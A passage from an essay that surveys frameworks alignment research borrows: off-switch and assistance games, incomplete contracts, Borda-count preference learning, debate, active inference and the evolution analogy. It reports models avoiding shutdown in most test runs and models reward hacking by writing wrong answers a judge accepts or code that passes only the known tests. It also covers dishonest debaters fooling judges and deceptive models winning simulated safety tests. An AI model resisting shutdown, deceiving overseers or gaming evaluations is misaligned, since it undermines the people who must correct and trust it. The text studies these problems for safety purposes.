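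In one of Carey's games, the system has a sign error 10% of the time. Half of those cases end in a loss of 50, which makes the average payoff negative whatever the human does. Hard-coding the system to obey the switch makes the average positive again, unless the system can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

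*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate about whether deference that depends on uncertainty is an advantage or a flaw. One argument for it is that a machine that obeys every order also obeys mistaken ones. Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed a partial safeguard, in which the system follows human orders at first and checks how well its model of the human predicts them. Poor predictions would suggest an error in the model. Carey answers that a system protected against some errors is still just as hard to correct when it has others.

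*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes separate rewards for safety that always take priority over the reward for the task. This ranking works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. A developer still has to specify the safety rewards correctly, but that may be easier than specifying everything people value.

The original theorem also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user's operating system is either the old or the new version, the code is written for one of the two, and all four combinations are equally likely. The user knows only which version the operating system is, and the assistant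 knows only which version the code is for.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New version | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should say yes only on the new version, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best policy for both therefore has the assistant bypass the user half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the human more information makes the assistant defer less.

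*Human Control* (2023) lists four conditions that together guarantee that an assistant of this kind shuts down when it should. Two of them are that the human never requests shutdown unnecessarily and that the assistant knows what the human has observed, and few real situations meet both. Theorists are still extending the framework. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) covers repeated interaction.

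### Assistance games and shutdown on real systems

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, usually with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) solved a much larger one in a version of Minecraft, where an assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. The algorithm predicts the plan and the person's next moves, then searches for helpful actions. In one case the assistant had built some walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others.

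Players rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for one trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for a human expert. The framework can therefore produce a useful assistant, but the experiment did not include an off switch, and Laidlaw and colleagues left language models to future work. Other developers train language models with simulated users, for example to ask clarifying questions, and *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reviews this work. Such training resembles an assistance game, though developers could easily have had the idea without the theory.

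Researchers have also tested whether existing language models accept shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses the most comprehensive test, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. A request to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% or less in the OpenAI models but only to 72% in Grok 4, which needed much stronger wording.

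Google DeepMind researchers later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them how to comply. Thorstad therefore considers the test weak evidence that models would resist a clear request with a stated reason. The test is also weak evidence for or against the off-switch theorem, because these models learned in other ways and were not designed to be uncertain about a shared reward. Thorstad also complains that proposed solutions to the shutdown problem make models less capable, which agrees with what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found about uncertainty.

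### Incomplete contracts

An employer can't write a contract that covers every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that a developer who writes a reward function has the same problem. Economists attribute the gaps in contracts to unforeseen events, the cost of drafting, and facts that a court couldn't verify. Similarly, developers overlook side effects, have limited engineering time, and don't know how to measure some of the things they care about. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to drive in circles collecting points without finishing the race.

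Faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, even with good engineering. Economists respond to this problem by looking for the best incomplete contract. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that a strong incentive for an easily measured task can draw effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, a developer who can't reliably reward a self-driving car for being considerate may have to weaken its reward for speed.

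This result assumes a worker with their own interests and limited effort to divide between tasks. A model has no wages or free time to protect, although training can still push it to sacrifice one goal for another. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge this difference. The designer sets the AI's goal, so in principle the two should not conflict, but the system learns from the reward as written, and a conflict can arise wherever the reward differs from what the designer meant.

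Their most important example concerns what a contract leaves out. Someone paid for every box they carry across a room will walk around a vase that appears in the way, though the contract never mentions vases. They know that if they broke it, their employer might charge them for the damage or fire them, other employers might hear about it, and they would feel guilty. Courts and social norms fill the gaps in the contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. A general rule against disturbing things would not be enough, because breaking the vase may be right if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment.

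An AI system has no savings for a court to take and no career to protect. A court can make its developer pay, as Gabriel Weil proposed, but this changes the developer's incentives and affects the model only indirectly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest building systems that predict what a community would condemn and count that against an action, much as guilt does in people. Today's language models were trained on many descriptions of how people react to broken property, so they can probably supply much of what the reward leaves out. But a model may predict a norm correctly and still give it too little weight when the reward favours breaking it.

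The paper reports no experiments, and its analogy has led to little direct testing. Seven years later, *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) described the analogy's specific implications for language models as underexplored. The analogy explains well why reward design keeps failing, but it doesn't give developers a procedure for finding the missing terms.

### Preference learning as an election

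In post-training, developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train a "reward model" to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. The usual formula for the probability that someone prefers answer a to answer b is

P(a preferred to b) = e^(u(a)) / (e^(u(a)) + e^(u(b)))

where u is the score. If a scores 1 point higher than b, the formula predicts that 73% of people will prefer a.

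The formula treats disagreement as noise around a single true score, but raters may want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when they do, the reward model ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that adds up how often each option beats the others. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted number of wins matches its actual number, so the answer with the most wins gets the highest score.

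Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 45% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 |

A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, yet B gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to C. Without C, A would have won by 0.55 to 0.45, so the result depends on which answers the developer compares. The majority could also make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's count to 0.90. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count rewards such tactics, so raters who want to influence a model have a reason to misreport their preferences.

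B may still be the right choice. No rater ranks it last, whereas 45% rank A last, and no voting rule is best in every respect. But comparisons don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average benefit. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Suppose information about grants for poor students is worth 20 to one student in five and wastes time worth 1 to each of the others. The information is worth 3.2 per student on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons.

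The theorem assumes unlimited data and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared. Real data sets contain only a few answers to each question, and a network has to generalise from them, so actual reward models follow the Borda count only approximately.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also designed a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores that is wider when raters disagree. They tested it on comparisons published by Anthropic, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred a harmful answer to a safe one in 25.1% of test cases built around "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. When one version of the new model judged each answer by a score near the bottom of its range, the rate fell to 13.4%. Accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary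 questions fell slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%.

These figures are for reward models, which the researchers did not use to train a chatbot. A developer who knows which question each rater answered can more simply train separate models for helpfulness and harm and then combine them. The new method is most useful when nobody recorded why raters disagreed. The theorem has held up better than the method because it describes what standard training already does, whether or not developers intend it to work as a vote.

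### Debate and interactive proofs

Complexity theory studies how much time and memory a computation needs. One of its results is that a weak computer can question more powerful computers to check claims about problems it could never solve alone. This procedure is called an interactive proof. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues applied the idea to AI and proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a human judges the debate.

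Suppose one debater reports the result of a calculation with a million steps, and the other says it is wrong. The first debater states the intermediate result at the halfway point. The second says which half contains the mistake, and they do the same with that half. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time can correctly decide any problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the full calculation is far too long for the judge to follow.

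The proof assumes that the honest debater can always find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this fails. A dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors could take too long for any computer, so the honest debater knows that one of the claims is false but can't say which. Researchers call this an "obfuscated argument", and such arguments also appeared in early experiments.

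Doubly-efficient debate, a fix from 2023, removes the problem by making the debaters write out a complete argument that a human could check. This gives up much of the advantage of debate, which is that the judge and the debaters can concentrate on one small part of the argument. In the 2025 version, a "prover" divides the claim into parts, and an "estimator" only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true. If one part in ten is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator gives each part a probability of 90%. The prover gets a large reward only if it shows that one of these estimates is too high or too low, which it can't do because it doesn't know where the mistake is either.

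In the new protocol, the estimator can defeat a correct argument if small doubts about its parts add up to serious doubt about the conclusion. A correct argument is therefore sure to win only if it is "stable". The claim that most studies support a drug is fairly stable if two-thirds of them do, because a few flawed studies wouldn't change the answer. A long chain of reasoning that fails if any link is wrong is much less stable. An honest estimator can still defeat a false argument that is unstable, so the protocol errs on the side of rejecting claims. The bound on the estimator's work grows very quickly with the number of parts, q, because it includes the factor 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten parts.

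An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of its authors found and corrected the error, and the current version dates from July 2026. The corrected theorem still assumes that human judgment is reliable on the small questions at the end of a debate.

### Human judges

In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but was less reliable when everyone had the same information. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the subject. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy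 did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer.

This result is encouraging for debate, but even after the debate, judges did only moderately better than the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several judges' votes with different weights gave 65.3% accuracy. The study had 507 judges across five experiments, so each result is based on about a hundred people.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that style can mislead judges. They wrote AI debates about detective stories, in which one debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, they rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgment, for example by adding jargon, length or logical fallacies. Among 369 judges, these changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage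 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

The tricks helped whichever side used them, so a dishonest debater could benefit. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so randomly chosen tricks might work less well. However, a debater that learns from thousands of verdicts would also keep whatever worked. The average effect was clear, but the study was too small to establish an effect for any one type of trick.

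### AI judges and training

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like weaker AI models to judge stronger ones. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. Its experiments tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct.

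Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairs. In those pairs the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers could check both conditions before relying on debate. In these experiments the benefit came from the first critique, which is closer to an ordinary second opinion, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This fits poorly with the theory, in which the judge's power comes from narrowing the dispute over many rounds.

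In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) went further and used debate to train a Gemini model on maths problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Researchers call this "reward hacking". With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

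Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain is small, but the stability may matter more, because on tasks without an answer key a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall or know when to stop training. When Kenton and colleagues made the judge weaker, an extra round of debate compensated, so the later rounds may be more useful in training than Elasky and colleagues found in testing.

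In preliminary runs, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit criticisms to 150 words, which also prevented the critic from fully explaining complicated mistakes. The limit is like a contract clause added after one party has exploited a gap. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

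### Influence on training and evaluation

Debate has changed practice the most. Researchers now use it in training experiments and compare the results with those of simpler methods. The recent tests come from several independent groups, including one led from Buenos Aires and another at Brown University. Researchers have mainly adopted the use of a critic, which doesn't require complexity theory, though work on the theory did identify obfuscated arguments as a danger and suggest ways to reduce it. The tests above used simpler formats than the 2025 protocol, so they don't show whether its guarantees matter in practice.

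Assistance games have produced a working assistant in Minecraft, but for language models they have mainly clarified when an AI would have a reason to accept correction. This is still useful, because developers then know to worry about overconfidence as well as bad goals. Much of the work on assistance games, including the Minecraft assistant, comes from the Berkeley group that developed the framework. When biologists adopted game theory, they replaced its rational players with inherited strategies. Alignment researchers have not yet found an equally good replacement for the rational human in the off-switch game.

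The Borda result explained a practice that was already widespread and gave developers a way to detect hidden disagreement among raters. Incomplete contracting has mostly clarified a problem by giving good reasons to expect gaps in any reward function, but developers still have to find those gaps by testing the model.

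## Criteria for judging a framework borrowed by alignment research

Debate took about eight years to get from a theorem to a training experiment. Funders and researchers usually have to judge a borrowed framework much sooner. The successes and failures of earlier borrowings suggest seven things to check.

| Criterion | Evidence behind it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| **Mapping.** A written list matches each borrowed term to something measurable in an AI system | Hopfield matched every symbol for a magnet to one for a network; Hull left many of his terms without firm measurements | Before work starts |
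| **Failed assumptions.** The list also covers source assumptions that do not hold for AI, and what replaces them | Maynard Smith and Price replaced rational choice with inheritance; deference in the off-switch game can break down when people err | Before work starts |
| **Plain wording.** The claim still adds something after an editor removes the borrowed vocabulary | "Edge of chaos" spread although Packard's evidence for it had failed; Shannon gave a similar warning in "The Bandwagon" | At the first draft |
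| **Correction.** Experts from both fields can find errors and publish them | Researchers trained in statistics exposed many doubtful power laws | From the start |
| **New result.** The framework gives a prediction or tool that existing methods lack | Theorists calculated the fractal of belief states before they looked for it in a network | After months |
| **Simpler rival.** The framework beats the best simple method at the same task | Sparse autoencoders lost to linear probes at detecting new types of harmful request | After months |
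| **Outside use.** People with no tie to the founders rely on it | Biologists everywhere use evolutionarily stable strategies | After years |

A reviewer can apply the first four criteria to a proposal of a few pages. Outside use is weak evidence on its own, because Hull's theory of learning had many users for two decades. Adding up the passes and failures would also be a mistake, because a framework that loses a fair comparison with a simpler method has a worse problem than one that outsiders haven't tried yet.

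### The free energy principle and active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed the free energy principle as a theory of the brain and later extended it to anything that stays distinct from its surroundings. It builds on a result in statistics. Suppose a system makes an observation, o, and has a model, p, of how hidden causes, s, produce observations. It also has a current belief about those causes, q. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) writes the free energy as

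F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

D measures how far q is from the belief that Bayes' rule would give. D is never negative, so

F ≥ −ln p(o)

Researchers call the right-hand side "surprise". It is large when the model gave the observation a low probability.

For example, a robot's model might give rain a probability of 0.5, and give wet pavement a probability of 0.8 if it rains and 0.2 if it doesn't. Wet pavement then has an overall probability of 0.5 and a surprise of 0.69. If the robot sees wet pavement but keeps its belief in rain at 0.5, F is 0.92. If it raises that belief to 0.8, as Bayes' rule requires, F drops to its minimum of 0.69.

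The only other way to reduce F is to act so that the resulting observation is more probable under the model. In active inference, the theory of behaviour based on the principle, designers represent an agent's goals by writing its preferences into its model as expectations, so a robot that "expects" a full battery will look for a socket. To choose between plans, the agent estimates each plan's "expected free energy", which is lower if the plan leads to preferred observations or reduces uncertainty.

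The framework appeals to alignment researchers because caution and curiosity come from the same formula as the rest of an agent's behavior, so a designer doesn't have to add them separately. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's well-being as the logarithm of the probability that the person's own model gives to what they experience, and harm as the negative of this number. An AI would infer the person's model and then act to bring about what that person prefers. While it was unsure, it would tend to ask questions, because the answers would reduce its uncertainty.

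In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) apply the theory to language models. They compare training text to what an animal senses, and a model's answers to an animal's actions. But they note that, unlike an animal, a language model mostly did not perceive the effects of its own answers. They predicted that if developers closed this loop, models would become more agentic and more aware of themselves, and would learn to change the world to fit their predictions.

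Engineers have also built agents based on these ideas. *AXIOM* (2025) describes one that outperformed popular deep-learning methods at simple games after each had practiced for only 10,000 steps.

Critics object that no observation could count against the free energy principle, and its advocates largely agree. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, call it "(almost) tautological" and compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which is not a guide to throwing a ball. A physicist who adds the details of a particular throw can use that principle to predict the ball's path. They argue that a researcher who commits to a specific model of an agent likewise has a theory that experiments can refute. According to *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), researchers have begun trying to distinguish active inference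 from rival theories of cognition.

*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) agrees that nobody can test the free energy principle but rejects the comparison with the principle of least action, because least action makes a claim about nature that could have been false. It instead compares the free energy principle to Noether's theorem, which links symmetries to conservation laws. Critics also say that users of the free energy principle mistake a description for the thing it describes. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, answer that the principle is a way of modelling systems that themselves model their surroundings, and that careful users don't make this mistake.

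It is reasonable to say that a failed model doesn't count against the free energy principle, but then a successful model doesn't count in its favour either. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) makes the related point that the hard part is deciding which of a theory's many assumptions deserve the credit or the blame. A reviewer should therefore score particular proposals and ignore the principle's generality.

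*Predictive Minds* does well on mapping and on failed assumptions. Its main prediction is less distinctive. Developers have since built agents that see the results of their actions within a task, but they did this on purpose and rewarded success, so almost any theory would lead us to expect more agentic models. A sharper test would be to train a model only to predict, let its outputs influence what it has to predict next, and check whether it learns to make its surroundings more predictable.

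The definition of well-being is harder to defend. Suppose a patient gives a full recovery a probability of 1% and then recovers. The natural logarithm of 0.01 is −4.6, so the definition would count the recovery as considerable harm. An advocate would reply that the model includes what the patient wants, so it should give recovery a high probability. But an AI would then have to work out from behaviour which parts of the model are wishes and which are forecasts. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that agents able to represent other people's models in this way don't yet exist. They also point out that a rock lying still does what everyone expects without helping anyone, and that an agent with a good model of people could use it to manipulate them.

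In plain words, their proposal is to infer what people want and to be careful while unsure, which researchers had already studied in assistance games. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes wisdom in terms of active inference but adds that its approach to alignment doesn't require an active inference implementation, so by the third criterion it uses active inference only as vocabulary. *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (2025) is more promising in this respect because it uses free energy to measure risk, and others can compare that measure with simpler ones.

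Existing comparisons test skill rather than safety. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) reviews studies in which active inference often does about as well as reinforcement learning, the standard method of training agents with rewards. In *JAXbounce*, Kaul, Klar and colleagues (2026) note that earlier active inference agents played Pong on grids as small as 5 by 6 squares. Their version of the game has continuous movement and includes a simple baseline, a short formula that calculates where the ball will land. Proposals to use active inference for alignment need a similar baseline and a task in which success means doing what a person wants. So far, active inference is a working method for small agents and a source of hypotheses for alignment.

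### The analogy between human evolution and AI training

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use evolution to argue that trained AIs will probably have goals nobody intended. Natural selection favoured animals that passed on their genes, but it produced people who want good food, friendship and love. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains this by the order in which abilities evolved. Animals had to eat long before any of them could understand nutrition, so they evolved a liking for sweetness instead. Similarly, squirrels hoard nuts without knowing what winter is. These substitutes worked until people invented new options, such as junk food, that satisfy the desire without serving its original function.

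Training also strengthens whatever produces good behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. "Help the user" and "make the user approve" may fit the training data equally well. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a model to acquire a mixture of such substitutes, which will diverge from its developers' intentions once it is more capable and has more options. They see some current chatbots' flattery of users as an early example. The great strength of their argument is that evolution, a long process that selected for one thing, did produce minds that want other things.

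In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) mainly argues against the related prediction that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead, as human abilities did, while its alignment fails to keep up. Evolution changes genes only slightly in each generation, and in Pope's account, what an animal learns is lost when it dies. A brain that updates twice a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates. Once people could pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learned through culture, knowledge grew about 100,000 times as fast as evolution alone could add it. AI developers already keep what a model learns in training, so Pope thinks AI has no similar gain left to make.

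Pope also denies that human desires show how a trained system behaves in a new environment. People today have learned from modern food throughout their lives, so in machine-learning terms they are a new training run on different data. The argument depends on a system that finished training and then encountered something new.

Other critics question different parts of the comparison:

- **The target.** *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* points out that evolution has no constant goal, while a developer who trains a model to sort pictures rewards the same thing throughout.
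- **The process.** *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to animal breeding, in which someone chooses the traits. Breeders have, after all, produced many friendly dogs.
- **The outcome.** *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that people are partly aligned with passing on their genes, since many of them want children who take after them.

Defenders have answered several of these points. *The Standard Analogy* accepts that the two processes differ but considers the differences irrelevant to its conclusion. Pope had proposed that if we know what caused something in evolution, and know that AI lacks that cause, we should stop citing evolution on that subject. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this rule would exclude most arguments from past cases. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls Pope's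 account of evolutionary history misleading. Some other animals do pass on what they learn. Young songbirds, for example, copy adults' songs.

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe a large difference between natural selection and AI training. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, so natural selection had to favour compact solutions, and sincere friendship may be one of them. Training adjusts billions of weights directly and can store far more separate patterns. They conclude that an AI is even less likely than an animal to develop values that people would recognise.

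The replies succeed for a modest version of the analogy, that selecting for behaviour doesn't guarantee the matching goal, because one real example is enough to establish that. To support an estimate of how likely bad goals are, evolution and training would have to be alike in whatever determines which goals form. Hesse required this kind of causal connection, and nobody has established it. The two sides also disagree about what training corresponds to. Yudkowsky and Soares match it to evolution, while Pope thinks it is closer to what one brain learns in a lifetime.

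The analogy has spread well beyond its founders, but mostly as an illustration. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, calls humans "a famous example" of the problem, but its reasoning works just as well without them, so by the third criterion the idea is good but doesn't need evolution. For example, if all the dogs in the training pictures are white, a network may learn to detect white instead of dogs, and its training score won't show the mistake.

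*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers a simpler alternative that leaves out genes and focuses on which motives would lead an AI to behave in ways that training reinforces. The AI might want a high score, play along to gain power later, or have many small motives that together earn rewards. These possibilities lead to different predictions. If developers credibly offer a high reward for doing something harmful, an AI that wants reward should accept, while one that wants influence after its release should refuse, because accepting would prompt developers to retrain it. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives.

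Some recent evidence fits the evolution analogy poorly. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing code that passes only the known tests, and that their misbehaviour increasingly resembles a desire to do well in training and evaluations. Developers did not intend this, as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict. But people mostly don't pursue genetic fitness itself, so a close analogy would suggest models that mostly care about things other than their score.

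Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes the book for never presenting a testable theory. Mechanize is an AI company and has an interest in the answer, but the criticism is fair for the book's predictions about superhuman systems that don't exist yet. The book's general expectation of unintended goals can be tested on today's models, as Redwood's observations illustrate.

Evolutionary theory can do more when AI systems themselves compete and reproduce. *The Selfish Machine* notes that natural selection produces altruism only under specific conditions. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) calculates some of them. In normal times, selection favours AIs that help people if

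rB > c

where c is the cost of helping, B is the reward people give in return, and r measures how well they direct rewards to the AIs that helped. This has the same form as a rule that W. D. Hamilton worked out for animals, in which r is how closely two relatives are related. If r is 0.6, the reward has to be more than 1.67 times the cost. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats safety testing as selection on a population of models. In most of its simulations, deceptive models with high scores and little real value took over, and preventing this without a large loss of performance required both better evaluators and tests that kept changing. Both papers meet the first criterion better than the older analogy does, but a researcher would still have to measure quantities such as r in real systems.

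### "What Is Life?" as a hard case

Criteria this strict might have ruled out some good ideas. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger argued in *What Is Life?* (1944) that a gene must be an "aperiodic crystal", a stable molecule whose parts follow no repeating pattern, so their order can carry information. This is a fair description of DNA, and in 1953 Francis Crick wrote to Schrödinger that the book had influenced both him and James Watson.

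A reviewer using the seven criteria in 1944 would still have marked the book down on most of them. Schrödinger shared the mistaken belief that genes were made of protein, and like Delbrück he hoped that studying life would reveal new laws of physics. He relied on a far too low estimate of about a thousand atoms per gene. He reported no experiment and offered no way to read the genetic message. The haemoglobin researcher Max Perutz titled his hostile review *'What is Life?' Fiction, Not Science*.

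It is hard to say how much biology would have lost without Schrödinger's book. According to Margo and Harman (2015), its first reviewers were guarded, and its fame grew after leading molecular biologists said it had influenced their careers. Readers who loved it but made no discoveries had less occasion to say so. Oswald Avery's group published evidence that genes consist of DNA the year the book was published, and Watson and Crick relied on X-ray photographs and chemical measurements that owed little to Schrödinger. The book may also have done some harm. *What Is Life? Revisited* (2025) argues that Schrödinger's emphasis on rigid structure encouraged biologists to think of the cell as a predictable machine, a view that increasingly conflicts with experiments.

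Even so, the book seems to have brought talented people into biology, a benefit that none of the seven criteria measures. Although the reviewer would have been right to reject the book as a theory of heredity, it would have been a mistake to discourage anyone from looking for the molecule.

Hindsight certainly shaped the criteria, because they come from cases with known outcomes. Someone applying them with only the information available at the time would have underrated some frameworks and overrated others. Hopfield offered no replacement for his assumption of symmetric connections, so his work would have scored lower on the second criterion. The blood-vessel theory of metabolic scaling would have passed most of the early checks, yet its universal law failed. Applying the criteria to active inference and the evolution analogy is not a blind test either, because both were already controversial.

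In a better test, two reviewers would separately score a set of new projects, and their sealed scores would be compared with the projects' independent use ten years later. If the reviewers disagreed on most of the scores, the criteria would need rewriting before the ten-year wait began.

Nora Ammann, a co-founder of PIBBSS, recommends a different safeguard in The Cognitive Revolution's *What Biological & Social Systems Can Teach us About AI*. She is suspicious of every analogy but has more confidence in a conclusion that several of them support. This helps only if the analogies are independent. Evolution, animal breeding and competition between companies are all forms of selection, so analogies to them could support the same conclusion because they share a mistake.

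### Exploring an idea and relying on it

Exploratory research can be worthwhile even if most projects fail. A three-month fellowship like PrincInt's costs about $12,000 per person in stipends. If one project in 20 produced a useful method, each useful method would cost $240,000 in stipends, much less than the cost of training a large model. To start such a project, a researcher probably needs only a draft mapping, a critic from each field and an early test that the idea could fail. *Predictive Minds* nearly meets these requirements, and *What Is Life?* would have met them with a good chemist's help.

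Even a method that is usually right may not be reliable enough for safety decisions. Suppose one in ten of a company's models is dangerous, and the company releases every model that a borrowed method passes as safe. If the method catches 95% of the dangerous ones, about one in 200 of the company's models will be both dangerous and released. That could be far too many if a single release could cause a catastrophe. A framework used for these decisions should meet the first six criteria on the type of model in question, since results from small networks may not carry over. If a decision can't wait years for outside groups to use the framework, an independent team should at least repeat the main test. Neither active inference nor the evolution analogy is close to meeting this standard.

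The standard of evidence also depends on the decision at stake. A weak analogy can justify an extra test, because a false alarm does little harm, but it can't justify removing a safeguard. Yudkowsky and Soares want developers to stop rushing to build superintelligence, which would be much more disruptive than an extra test. Even a moderate probability of extinction would be a strong reason to stop. But we can't estimate that probability from the analogy with evolution, so the case has to rest on more direct evidence, such as how models' motives change as they become more capable.
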